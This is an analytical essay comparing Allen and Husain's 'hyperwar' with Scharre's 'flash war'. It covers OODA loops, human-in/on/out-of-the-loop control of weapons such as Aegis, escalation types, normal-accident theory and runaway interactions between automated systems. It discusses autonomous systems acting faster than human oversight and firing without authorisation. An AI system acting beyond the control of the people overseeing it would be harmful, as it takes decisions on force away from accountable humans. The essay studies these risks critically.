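# Hyperwar and flash war: two accounts of conflict at machine speed

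## Decision loops, autonomy and kinds of escalation

Hyperwar is war in which machines make almost all the decisions, so that the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting runs almost instantly. Flash war is unintended escalation caused by opposing automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, gave "hyperwar" this meaning. The term "flash war" comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He based it on "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms cause market prices to fall sharply within minutes.

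Hyperwar is a way of fighting that a government might seek in the hope of winning, while flash war is a way for a conflict to get out of hand, which no government would want. People often treat the two terms as one because both describe combat faster than human thought. In his Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre noted that Chinese military academics have speculated about much the same prospect under another name, the "battlefield singularity".

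### The OODA loop

The modern form of the idea that quicker decisions win fights comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who flew F-86 Sabre fighters in the Korean War. Boyd described a fight as a cycle that each side keeps repeating: observe, orient, decide, act. In a dogfight, a pilot spots an enemy aircraft (observe), works out where it is heading and who has the better position (orient), picks a manoeuvre (decide) and moves the controls (act). The enemy pilot is doing the same, and each manoeuvre changes what the other pilot sees, so both have to start again.

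Suppose one pilot completes the cycle in two seconds and the other in three. By the time the slower pilot's turn takes effect, the other aircraft has moved, and he falls further behind with each cycle. Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of his opponent's.

Boyd advised commanders to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, to get inside their cycle (quoted in Zager and Zager, *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, 2017). According to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (2023), the Pentagon's plans for a command network across all the services rest on the same reasoning, that the side inside its opponent's cycle holds the initiative because the opponent must keep observing and orienting afresh. US Navy doctrine adds that only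 speed relative to the enemy matters. If both sides halve their decision time, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to think.

The evidence that speed was decisive in Korea is weak. The Air Force credited the Sabre with about ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost, which puzzled Boyd, since the MiG climbed and accelerated better. He argued that the Sabre's bubble canopy let its pilot see more and its hydraulic controls let him switch manoeuvres sooner, so that he completed the loop faster. Robinson accepted the ten-to-one ratio in an earlier book but has since dropped it. The later estimates he collects range from 8.2 to 1 down to between 1.1 and 1.5 to 1. One of them puts the ratio at only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions and about 9 to 1 against all other MiG-15 units, which suggests that training mattered more than the canopy. Nearly half the MiGs that two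 less experienced Soviet divisions lost between January and August 1952 went down while taking off or landing, not in dogfights that a pilot could win by deciding faster. Boyd denied that the idea came from Korea and credited later flight tests of two prototype fighters.

Zager and Zager think the emphasis on speed misreads Boyd. They say the aim is to disorient the opponent, as in Operation Bolo during the Vietnam War. American fighters flew bomber routes, used bomber call signs and carried electronics that imitated bombers. North Vietnamese controllers sent up interceptors against what they took for easy targets, and lost heavily. The Americans won because they knew how the controllers would interpret the radar picture, and did not need to decide faster. Zager and Zager add that Boyd recognised that someone who relies on ready-made responses can act very quickly on what he observes, but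 becomes predictable. The same drawback applies quite strongly to a machine running on fixed rules.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

Still, if relative speed wins, as the popular reading of Boyd holds, the obvious way to save time is to remove the wait for human approval. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of the Phalanx, which US Navy ships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. Waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship, so the crew can set the Phalanx to find and engage missiles by itself. Leys concludes that autonomy is both a cause and an effect of faster war.

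CNAS (2015) defines three phrases for how much control a person keeps over a machine's decisions. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person to take a positive action. With a human on the loop, it continues without waiting, but the person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and the person cannot intervene.

Aegis, a ship-defence system, covers most of that range. It connects a warship's radar to its weapons through a central computer, and more than eighty US Navy ships carried it when Scharre described it in *Army of None* (2018). The ship's officers write rules for how the computer treats each kind of threat, and the captain decides when to activate them. Aegis has four settings for firing.

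| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does | Position of the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Shows the object on radar | Prepares the shot and fires | In the loop |
| Semi-Auto | Calculates part of the shot | Makes the final decision to fire | In the loop |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the process | Must still take a positive action before firing | In the loop |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets its parameters | Can stop the engagement | On the loop |

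Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training centre, had a crew fire simulated missiles for Scharre in each setting. The manual shot took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took what Scharre called a handful of heartbeats. Even then, an officer kept his hand on a key that disables the weapons, enabling them for the shot and disabling them again right afterwards. In a last run, the crew let the computer fire and then destroyed the missile in flight.

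Full automation saves less than a minute per shot. Galluch defended it on the grounds that manual control works against one or two missiles, but a watch of ten or twelve people can miss something when cruise missiles arrive from several directions while the ship is also fighting small boats and directing aircraft. He sailed for months with no automatic rules active, but kept them tested and ready to switch on within seconds. A captain can also mix the settings, for instance using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles, which may arrive with less warning.

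No Aegis setting puts the crew out of the loop. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview in the US Army's acquisition magazine, Army AL&T, Scharre said the crew would be out of the loop if they turned on Auto-Special, pointed the ship at enemy territory and all got off. The software would be exactly the same. An operator who is nominally on the loop is also out of it in practice if missiles come in too quickly to judge whether a shot is a mistake. Leys calls a supervisor in that position "at best irrelevant".

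According to Leys, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objects to these categories altogether. It argues that they draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and that the division of tasks between the two can change during a single mission. Aegis is an example, since it can run several settings at once. But the categories are still useful for flash war, where what matters is whether anybody can stop an exchange in time.

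### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Governments have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from the US research organisation CNA, uses a common one: a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention. If that means nobody has to approve the individual attack, the definition covers Aegis in Auto-Special, even with a full crew watching, but not the other three settings. The Pentagon's 2012 directive likewise counts both supervised and unsupervised systems, according to Leys. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than a person in the loop, and Scharre (2023) found that wording unchanged when the Pentagon revised the directive.

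A decision-support system sorts data or recommends actions to a person who still makes the decision. Leys describes a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which software suggests courses of action to air commanders and helps direct both human pilots and robotic aircraft. Such software does not fire weapons, but it can shorten every step of Boyd's loop before the action. A commander short of time may also accept its recommendations without checking them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The person is then still formally in the loop, but the loop runs at close to machine speed. The software also affects people who never use it. Leys expects political leaders to keep making the strategic decisions, but to get their information and options from commanders who work alongside computers. Counting autonomous weapons would therefore understate how much machines determine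 the pace of a war.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Each side judges for itself where the threshold is, so the two may disagree about whether anyone has crossed it. Introducing a single new weapon may cross it even when dropping a hundred more bombs on the same kind of target might not.

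In deliberate escalation, a side takes a step it knows is escalatory. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British war economy. The campaign brought the United States into the war sooner than Germany had expected.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't foresee that its opponent will consider the act an escalation. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target simply because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

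Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically.

Each kind of escalation has a different remedy. A threat of retaliation can deter a government from escalating deliberately, but it cannot deter one that does not realise it is escalating. A government is less likely to escalate unknowingly if it understands what its opponent cares about. Better equipment, training and procedures make accidents rarer but do not rule them out.

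Flash war covers only unintended escalation, which can be accidental or inadvertent, and automated weapons make these two kinds harder to tell apart. Leys suggests that a weapon might adopt a strategy of striking first that its commanders never foresaw. That would be accidental escalation because nobody with authority wanted the shot, even though nothing malfunctioned. The escalation is inadvertent if a commander switches on a system knowing what it will fire at, but the opponent considers the shot far more serious than the commander did.

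### Fast combat without fast escalation

A battle can be fast while the war around it stays limited. In April 1988, after a US frigate hit an Iranian mine in the Persian Gulf, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms and sank several Iranian ships. The fighting lasted a day and did not grow into a general war. In April 2024, Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel, and no full-scale war followed at the time. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) uses that case to argue that truly inadvertent wars are rare, because leaders decide whether and how to answer each move and often try to de-escalate.

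This is a serious argument against expecting flash wars, but it draws on cases in which leaders had time to choose, and a flash war by definition gives them none. The argument applies to conflict between automated systems only if those systems leave enough time between exchanges for leaders to choose.

Escalation can also be slow. The American submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping in the Second World War grew from almost nothing until it had wrecked Japan's economy, and no single sinking marked the change.

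Leys works through both possibilities in scenarios adapted from real crises. In one, an autonomous American aircraft rams a Chinese drone that has come too close to a piloted fighter. The collision happens at machine speed, but Leys thinks both governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died. He compares the outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December. He worries that governments would patrol more if losses mattered less, making such crises more common though less dangerous.

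Another scenario has American submersibles patrolling the South China Sea with orders to sink Chinese warships. The two sides have destroyed each other's communications, so news of a ceasefire two weeks later does not reach the submersibles, and one of them sinks a cruiser during the peace talks. China breaks off the talks after American officials admit that they cannot call off the submersibles. Speed plays no part in this escalation. These scenarios are thought experiments, and they show only that machines could either escalate or calm a crisis.

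### Evidence for something that has not happened

Nobody has recorded a flash war, so Leys applies what researchers know about crises to what they know about the weapons. Anyone who wants to test the idea has to do something similar with other kinds of evidence.

Financial markets provide the clearest record of fast algorithms triggering each other, especially in the flash crash of 2010. But traders seek profit and share a regulator who can halt trading, and neither is true of armies at war. Accidents with automated weapons and warning systems involve real military equipment, although most show one side's system failing rather than two systems provoking each other. Wargames and experiments show how people respond to machines under pressure, but without the fear and stakes of a real crisis. With language models, researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times, though a model choosing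 from a written list of options is very different from a weapon in the field. Recent wars have real stakes, but governments keep much of the record secret, and when a war stays limited, little evidence remains of how close it came to escalating.

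## Hyperwar: where the term came from and what Allen and Husain claim

Allen and Husain say the word "hyperwar" is older than their use of it, although people often credit them with coining it. In their book, they write that during the Second World War it implied a global war fought in many theatres at once. They name no speaker or document from those years, so this part of the history depends on their word. There is much better evidence for the meaning that US air-power writers gave the word in the 1990s. Their concept did not involve artificial intelligence, but several objections to it also apply to Allen and Husain's later idea.

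### Striking a whole country at once

In early 1991 a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in Operation Desert Storm, which opened with an air attack on Iraq itself. John Warden, a US Air Force colonel and the main architect of the air plan, pictured an enemy state as five rings. From the centre outwards, they were: leadership, essentials such as electricity and fuel, roads and factories, the population, and the armed forces. An army has to fight its way in from the outer ring, but aircraft can go straight to the centre. Warden wanted to use them for what he called parallel war, hitting vital points throughout the system at nearly the same moment, before the defender could repair anything or shift its defences.

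According to Warden's chapter in Schneider and Grinter's *Battlefield of the Future* (1998), the coalition attacked more than a hundred key targets within minutes. In the first 24 hours it struck three times as many targets as the US Eighth Air Force hit in Germany in all of 1943. Colonel Richard Szafranski, another contributor to the volume, used "hyperwar" for parallel attacks that happen simultaneously or at great speed.

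Szafranski doubted that any of this was new. The American plan for nuclear war had long called for near-simultaneous attacks on Soviet leaders, nuclear forces, industry and other military targets. Warden's rings applied the same logic to conventional bombing. But he thought the switch to conventional weapons mattered a great deal in practice, because governments face fewer constraints on using them.

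He also denied that the attacks on Iraq were simultaneous. The coalition had to suppress Iraq's air defences before its aircraft could move freely over the country, so the attacks were sequential, even if they came in quick succession. Iraq was a small and weak opponent, and Szafranski quoted an unnamed senior air officer who compared winning control of its skies to "shooting at a tethered goat". A more capable enemy could bury its command posts under schools and build its weapons in civilian factories. It could also respond in ways the planners had not foreseen, as Iraq did with its mobile Scud missiles, which might have split the coalition if nobody had hunted them.

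*Hyperwar: The Legacy of Desert Storm*, an unsigned study written soon after the war, adds two warnings about speed. The first is that the bombing moved faster than the intelligence that should have guided it. Pilots reportedly hit several targets that were already destroyed, and regularly flew past sites that later turned out to be central to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The second is that if surprise helps the attacker so much that the defender probably cannot recover, leaders in a crisis will feel great pressure to strike first.

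Although the strikes of 1991 were fast, the decisions behind them were slow. Szafranski complained that the Air Tasking Order, the document that assigns aircraft to targets, took so long to produce that it always directed attacks at an enemy that had already changed. Allen and Husain's version of hyperwar in effect addresses that complaint.

### Moving the speed from the strike to the decision

Allen and Husain published "On Hyperwar" in July 2017 in Proceedings, the US Naval Institute's magazine, which had printed a version of Szafranski's essay in 1995. They used the existing term "hyperwar" for a new kind of conflict that machines wage with artificial intelligence, and they considered its arrival as important as that of cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg.

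In Allen and Husain's book, people give only broad instructions at the start. Machines then run almost the whole OODA loop. They plan the mission, carry it out and adjust it as conditions change, making thousands of decisions without further instructions. Husain told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news outlet, in August 2017 that the aim was to shrink the cycle "to nothingness". He expected it to become so short that keeping humans in the loop would be almost impossible in most places.

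Allen had commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan and later became president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Husain founded and ran SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas, and therefore had a commercial interest in the future he was describing. The company's press published the book, a collection of essays credited to Husain, Allen and Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. When C4ISRNET asked which technologies Washington should fund first, Husain's list included natural language understanding and predictive maintenance. SparkCognition made a product of each kind, and he had described both to the same interviewer. His commercial interest is a reason to check each step of his argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

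Allen and Husain made much of their case through vignettes, short invented scenes of future fighting, so there is little combat evidence to check it against. *On War and Hyperwar*, an article from the University of Denver's Korbel School, argues that discussion of future war too often consists of speculation inspired by science fiction. A vignette can show how a weapon might work if everything went to plan, but not how often that would happen or how the enemy would respond.

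### What faster decisions are supposed to achieve

Human commanders can make only so many decisions before they need rest, and Husain and Allen argue that tired commanders fall back on instinct. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on judges who decide appeals wrongly when short of glucose. Software does not tire, and anyone who has it can copy it onto cheap hardware. They conclude that an army could have essentially "an infinite supply of tactical, operational, and strategic decision-making".

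This works best for tactics. A large drone swarm must make thousands of small decisions about where to fly and what to aim at. Many of these decisions are similar, and their results are visible within seconds. Husain expects developers to train such software in simulation, which is feasible when the simulator can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

Strategic decisions are different. The outcome of a war depends on a few of them, such as whether to fight, what to fight for and when to stop. Leaders usually lack knowledge of what the enemy government wants and how much it will endure, and running a million copies of a program provides no more of this information than running one. If the program is wrong about the enemy's intentions, every copy is wrong in the same way, whereas officers, even tired ones, might disagree. Husain and Allen also leave the broad instructions to people, so it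 is unclear who would use an unlimited supply of strategic decisions.

Husain and Allen's second claim is that machine coordination could let a small force neutralise a much larger one through repeated strikes. An attacker needs to be stronger only at one place, for as long as the defender cannot reinforce it. To find such a place, planners have to work through many possibilities for how the enemy might resupply and move. They must then pick targets, position their own units and keep them clear of return fire. If machines did all this at once, scattered sensors and weapons could come together, strike and disperse before the defender had reacted.

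Faster planning shortens only part of the attack, because the drones still have to fly to the target and some tasks must come before others, as they did over Iraq. The advantage would also disappear if the defender had similar software and could send help just as quickly.

Communications are another difficulty. Husain and Allen criticise today's remotely piloted drones because an enemy can jam the link to the pilot and because the link's delay rules out high-speed air combat. They want drones to carry their own decision software, which would help a single drone and perhaps a swarm whose members stay close together. But many swarms spread across a theatre could hardly achieve the claimed "perfect coordination" without long-distance links, which an enemy can also jam.

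C4ISRNET lists "instant mission adaptations" among the effects in the 2017 article. In the book, for example, a swarm adjusts when it loses a member. This is probably the most plausible claim, because the machines are only finding another way to do a job someone has already given them. Such adaptation also answers part of Szafranski's objection that a fixed plan fails against an enemy who changes.

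Finally, Husain and Allen claim that supply will become much simpler. An army has to feed, clothe and protect its soldiers, and send a medical team when one of them is wounded. They say robots will mainly need energy and ammunition, and very little of either while idle. A larger share of the force could then fight instead of supporting the fighters. In time, directed-energy weapons might even use the energy as ammunition.

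Their list omits repair, although machines break down and one of SparkCognition's own products existed to predict when they would. A force that needs little except energy would also be in serious trouble if its supply were cut off. Warden illustrated this danger with General George Patton's Third Army, which advanced rapidly across France in 1944. He imagined the Germans cutting off its fuel, which would have slowed a dangerous army without a battle.

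### The case for adopting it first

Allen and Husain soon extended the argument from battles to the relative power of states. In *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (Proceedings, August 2018), they argued that conventional wars have mostly been decided by which country could field more troops and keep them fighting longer. They set aside small nuclear-armed states such as Israel and North Korea. They expected autonomous systems to soon do soldiers' work, from analysing intelligence to killing, so the number of fit people a country could call up would matter less.

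Husain had already told C4ISRNET that the quality of those people would matter less too. An older fighter jet without a cockpit might beat a newer one with a pilot, since it could manoeuvre in ways a human body cannot withstand. The United States had an edge because it could afford more training than any other country. Software needs no such training, so Husain expected that edge to shrink.

In April 2018, Allen and Darrell West published a Brookings paper on AI more generally. Meanwhile, the word "hyperwar" entered the debate on European defence. *Hyperwar*, a book chapter on that subject, calls for deterrence against a mixture of hybrid, cyber and hyper-warfare, and suggests that NATO should not simply match Russia's shorter-range nuclear missiles.

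Allen and Husain made the competitive argument most directly in December 2021, in a talk to a Pentagon programme called Strategic Multilayer Assessment. By then the definition had loosened. According to the published summary, *AI Will Change War* (2021), Allen described hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through "advanced and advancing technologies", a description broad enough to include the telegraph. He urged the United States to adopt the technology early because its adversaries were already investing heavily. He argued that if the United States lagged, it would decide more slowly, hit targets less accurately and be easier to surprise.

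He also said that moving quickly through the OODA loop would force opponents to close their own loop to zero, "leading to a moral collapse". This wording is strange, since in the book a loop close to zero makes a force strong. He presumably meant that an opponent with no time left to decide would lose the will to fight.

Iraq in 1991 is the obvious precedent, and it gives the idea little support. Warden wrote that Saddam Hussein failed for several weeks to understand what the bombing was doing to him, partly because it had wrecked the communications he needed to find out. The planners intended to send him accurate damage reports but never managed to. Szafranski pointed out that leaders in that position may not realise they are paralysed, and so may not behave as if they were. An opponent that does realise how little time it has might give up, as Allen expected, but it might equally hand its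 decisions to its own machines or attack while it still can.

The advice to move first also fits badly with what the two men say about the technology. Husain told the same audience that advanced software had already spread widely, and the claim about unlimited command depends on software being easy to copy. If so, a country that adopted the technology early would not stay ahead for long. It might still need the technology to avoid falling behind, but that is a defensive reason, and its rivals can make the same argument.

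### The battlefield singularity and the question of control

Scharre explains the Chinese idea of a "battlefield singularity" as a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decision-making. It differs from hyperwar mostly in emphasis. Husain and Allen present removing people from the loop largely as a source of advantage, whereas a singularity is a threshold that an army might cross without wanting to. Rivalry between China and the United States pushes their armies toward that threshold. In 2017 Husain cited China's plan to be the dominant AI power by 2030 as a reason for the United States to lead in both AI research and its use.

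Allen and Husain pay far less attention to losing control than to gaining an advantage. They don't discuss escalation where their book defines hyperwar and explains its effects. Husain told C4ISRNET that too little human control, too soon, would put "transparency and safety" at risk, but he immediately added that too much would leave the United States at the mercy of faster enemies. The 2021 summary mentions a moral dilemma over autonomous weapons in a single sentence, which also says that adversaries are already investing in them. It calls for safer and more explainable systems as a way to keep a competitive edge.

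Husain thought machines could make war less harmful in some ways. A swarm could take risks that commanders would not ask of soldiers, confirming a target at close range and then killing one person with a small charge. He also wanted prosecutions of anyone who fielded systems that broke the laws of war. These safeguards protect civilians from individual attacks but do nothing to stop a conflict from growing.

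The C4ISRNET interviewer asked him whether hyperwar would change deterrence. He said that it would, and talked mainly about how the number of missiles needed to deter an attack would change if AI helped them get past defences. He did not consider what a government might do in a crisis if it feared that its deterrent was about to stop working. A quarter of a century earlier, the unsigned study of Desert Storm had warned of a closely related problem, the pressure to strike first.

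Husain's statements about the limits of automation are also hard to reconcile. He said that people choose whether to start hostilities, and that a person may still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, especially in peacetime and in small conflicts. But he also expected the next war between major powers to begin with a cyber attack, which he said machines could initiate and control. A war could then begin without anyone choosing to start it, unless switching on the software counts as that choice.

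## Flash war: Scharre's argument from accidents to escalation

Allen and Husain say little about wars that nobody chose to start. Scharre makes a separate argument about them, which begins with accidents in machines and ends with armed forces fighting when their own governments don't want them to. Most of its steps have good support from other fields, but the last one, from an accident to a growing exchange of fire, is still a conjecture.

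### Where the term comes from

The term "flash war" goes back at least to 13 April 2015, when Scharre spoke to diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. In CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), he described the flash crash of 2010 and suggested that autonomous weapons could interact in equally unexpected ways. He said a flash war "would benefit no one", and he wanted countries to agree on "rules of the road" because they were unlikely to share their algorithms.

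Ten months later he set out the reasoning at length in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The report is more than fifty pages long, but the term "flash war" appears only once, in the conclusion. There Scharre writes that hacking or unexpected interactions between autonomous systems could lead to a flash war, in which conflicts "quickly spiral out of human control". Most of the report before that sentence is about accidents on one side, such as weapons firing on friendly forces.

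Scharre used "Flash War" as the title of Part IV of his 2018 book *Army of None*, which has chapters on an arms race in speed, cyberspace and more intelligent machines. In a Foreign Policy article that September, he warned that accidents could cause conflicts to get out of control. He was more tentative in a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He asked whether "something like a flash war" could happen, and thought it might take several decades for large-scale combat to become too fast for people.

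Scharre used the term "flash war" in 2015, but *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) credits it to a 2017 paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. UNIDIR may well have picked up the term from Scharre, since it lists him among the participants in an expert meeting it held in April 2016.

### Accidents that nobody can rule out

Scharre starts from a theory by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in high-risk technologies. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in the long run if a system is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity here means that the parts can affect each other in ways the designers never considered. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack between the parts that one failure spreads before anyone can react. Perrow called the resulting failures "normal accidents" because they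 follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare.

The textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut itself down, but the core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam and stuck open, and its indicator light also failed.

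All this took 13 seconds. The operators, who had about 2,000 alarms in the control room, needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. In the meantime, some of the steps they took to correct the problem were wrong, although they were using the best information they had. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

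Plenty of evidence from spacecraft, airliners and power plants supports this part of the argument. But a commander can't tell from "unavoidable in the long run" how soon to expect an accident. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft each time it meets one, the chance of at least one such attack is about 63 per cent after 10,000 encounters and over 99 per cent after 50,000. Scharre points out that even with a risk this low, a major campaign could involve millions of encounters and therefore hundreds of attacks on friendly forces.

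The true figure is also hard to know in advance. After NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at around 1 in 100. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

By the same arithmetic, a flash war is less likely than an accident on one side. Two hostile automated forces would meet in a crisis far less often than an air-defence battery meets friendly aircraft, so the wrong combination of faults could take a very long time to occur. Routine patrols by both sides in a disputed sea would shorten that time by making encounters more frequent.

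Some organisations also have fewer accidents than Perrow's theory might suggest. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Scharre doubts that armed forces in many countries could keep to the same standard with autonomous weapons, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

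### Why a machine's mistake can do more damage

Scharre concedes that autonomous weapons might fail less often than people do, but he is concerned about what he calls damage potential, the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrected it. This depends on the weapon's firepower, speed, ammunition and range, and on how long a person needs to intervene.

Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars, and supposes that the seeker mistakes friendly or civilian objects for targets. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that somebody has chosen. It can hit at most one wrong target, which must be within its narrow view. A Harpy, a drone that destroys itself along with its target, can also hit only one, but it's more likely to find a wrong target because it can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A drone that carried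 several missiles and needed no approval could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If an operator had to approve each shot, the same drone would probably fire one stray missile before the operator stopped the attack.

A software fault does more damage if an army owns many copies of the weapon, since a fault in one is probably in all of them. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. A shared fault shut down all the onboard computers on eight US F-22 fighters when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers had missed the fault, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft.

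Simultaneous failure is a well-established danger, and it matters more for escalation than one would expect from the number of casualties. A government can explain a single stray missile as a mistake, but if a whole fleet fires at once, the other side will find it much harder to believe that nobody gave an order.

The risk that an accident leads to escalation arises with drones that can return to base. A Harpy can't be recovered, so nobody can send one on patrol, and launching it is already a decision to use force. An armed drone that can return could patrol a disputed area while the two governments were still at peace. Commanders might even prefer it in a tense period, since there would be no crew to lose. If it could also fire without approval, they would have come close to letting it decide whether to start hostilities. Even without malfunctioning, it might hit the kind of target its makers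 intended at a moment when its commander wanted no shooting.

Human crews avoid this by using judgment that is hard to write down as rules. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people can work with orders as vague as permission to defend themselves without starting a war. He wasn't sure AI would understand the consequences in the same way, but said it might. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that developers could train language models to be flexibly cautious and consider the stakes.

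If she is right, the argument is somewhat weaker, because many of Scharre's older examples involve software that followed fixed rules too literally. But systems that learn also fail in odd ways. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, whose work Scharre cites, found that image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

### Secret software, slow supervisors and no referee

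An army can test its own systems against each other but not against an enemy's secret software. The enemy has good reason to keep it secret, because anyone who can predict what a system will do can trick it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. So even two governments that want to avoid an accident have a reason to withhold the information needed to foresee it. The EFF, an American digital rights group, similarly calls the interactions between opposing nations' systems "impossible to model".

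"Impossible" is probably too strong. Armies watch each other's patrols and exercises for years, and can test their software against a range of guesses about what the other side has. Such tests would catch the common problems but miss the rare combinations that cause accidents like Three Mile Island. A software update could also make years of observation out of date.

A person on the loop, such as an operator on an Aegis ship facing fast missiles, may be too slow to stop a mistake. Scharre compares such a supervisor to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car travelling at motorway speed in dense traffic. A steering wheel would give that driver only "the illusion of control".

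Extra time does not help people who have misunderstood the machine. In June 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised within 11 seconds of the autopilot switching off that they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, but they repeatedly misread what it was doing until it stalled and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A supervisor in combat would have to understand the enemy's machines as well as their own.

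Scharre's preferred remedy is to keep a person in the loop wherever communications allow. If someone has to approve each shot, one mistake does not automatically lead to the next, so the system is less tightly coupled. Scharre says the American C-RAM, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, works this way. Its software tracks the incoming round and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms the target before the gun fires.

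But this restrains only the side that adopts it, and war, as Scharre puts it, has "no arbiter" who could halt both sides. Governments can contact each other, but they may not believe what they hear. During the false missile alarm of 1983, Soviet officers could have asked Washington over the hotline whether it had launched. Scharre doubts that the answer would have helped, because a government that had launched would be unlikely to admit it.

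### Work's question

Given these risks, governments might decide to keep people in the loop. In May 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked whether they could do so if their competitors did not. He imagined competitors who "go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people. If the Terminators turned out to decide faster, he asked, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Scharre quotes the question in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2018) and was still repeating it in 2025.

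A government in that position might adopt machines it distrusts because it fears losing without them. That fear may arise even before anyone has built the machines. In his Geneva talk, Scharre said that fear of being left behind could set off a race to build autonomous weapons, although no country had said it was building them.

Business offers some evidence that competition can overcome caution. According to Price and colleagues, the Man Group, an investment firm, at first quarantined an AI trading system because its engineers could not explain the system's trades. The firm used the system more widely after test runs kept making money, and AI now helps manage more than $12 billion of its funds. But unlike an investment firm, which can see fairly soon whether its software makes money, an army may not find out whether its software works until it is at war.

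Work's question also has a less alarming answer than he implied. Fast, bad decisions win only where speed matters more than judgment. Speed may matter more when shooting down missiles, but this is much less likely when choosing what to attack. A force that kept choosing the wrong targets would waste its ammunition, and its rivals would have no reason to copy it.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that what works on the battlefield will decide how armies change, and that using a technology well matters more than having it first. He still expected strong pressure to take people out of the loop in some situations. He liked the idea of a speed limit on war but did not know how anyone would impose one.

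### Whether an exchange would grow

Together, these steps make it quite likely that automated forces will sometimes do things nobody intended, and that people will be slow to stop them. But they don't show that the other side's machines will respond by escalating. Without that escalation, the result is an accident, perhaps a deadly one, rather than a flash war.

Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), an opinion piece from the week of Scharre's talk, gives a good example of two programs that pushed each other's prices up. Two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on insect genetics. The first seller's program always set its price at 1.27059 times the second's, and the second seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268. On 18 April 2011 the price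 passed $23.6 million.

Neither program had broken down. The price rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1. If the first seller had used a multiplier below about 1.0017, the product would have been less than 1 and the price would have fallen.

The same reasoning applies to an exchange of fire. The response ratio is the strength of each reply compared with the act it answers. An exchange grows if the ratio stays above 1 and dies out if it stays below. Faster replies leave people less time to notice, but they don't change whether the exchange grows or dies out. From a starting price of $100, the booksellers' programs would have needed about 52 rounds to pass $23 million. That would take more than seven weeks at one round a day, but about five seconds at ten rounds a second.

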